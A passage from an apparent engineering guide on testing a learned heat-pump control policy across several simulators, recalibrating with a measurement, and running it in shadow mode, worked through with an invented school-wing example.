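6. Run the chosen policy in shadow mode.

If the policy stays within the limits in every remaining simulator and beats the simple rule, the team can deploy it in stages. If the result depends on an uncertainty that a practical measurement could resolve, the team should take that measurement, recalibrate, and repeat the tests. If the doubts concern only certain actions or weather, the team can restrict the policy to the actions and weather that are not in doubt.

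In an invented example, a heat pump warms a school wing where evening classes run until 8 pm. Electricity costs 60 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 8 pm and 20 cents at other times, and the rooms must stay above 19 °C. The wing loses 1 kilowatt of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and the heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity. The old controller always held 21 °C, so its records fit thermal time constants of 30, 45 and 60 hours equally well.

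On a day at 0 °C, leaving the heating off makes the rooms too cold, and holding them at 21 °C costs $44.80. With the 45-hour time constant, pausing the heating from 4 to 8 pm avoids $16.80 of expensive electricity but adds about $5.40 for reheating, which cuts the bill by roughly a quarter. No constant setting can do that, so the scenario is a fair test. The sweep and the physical checks revealed no problems.

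The policies trained in the 45-hour and 60-hour simulators pause for the full four hours. In the 30-hour simulator, a pause that long leaves the rooms at 18.4 °C. One measurement could determine which simulator is right, so the decision is to recalibrate.

On a Saturday when the building is empty and it is 5 °C outside, the team switches the heating off for four hours. The three simulators predict that the rooms will cool to 19.0, 19.6 and 20.0 °C, and they cool to 19.3 °C. That implies a time constant of about 36 hours, or 34 to 38 if the thermometer is off by a tenth of a degree. With a time constant of 36 hours, the planned pause would have left the rooms at 18.8 °C on a 0 °C day. After retraining, the policy preheats the rooms to 21.5 °C, and they stay just above 19 °C even if the time constant is 34 hours.

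During two weeks of shadow mode, the team finds a sunlight sensor that always reads zero and replaces it. Nobody has tested the wing in frost, when a heat pump also delivers less heat. The team therefore restricts the policy to days above freezing and leaves colder days to the old controller.

If daily energy use varies by 20 percent, a field trial could confirm a 25 percent saving with about five days of each controller. But if the simulator predicts that the policy saves only 2 percent more than a fixed rule that heats to 21.5 °C by four o'clock and then stops heating until eight, confirming the difference would take 800 days of each, and the school might reasonably install the rule instead.
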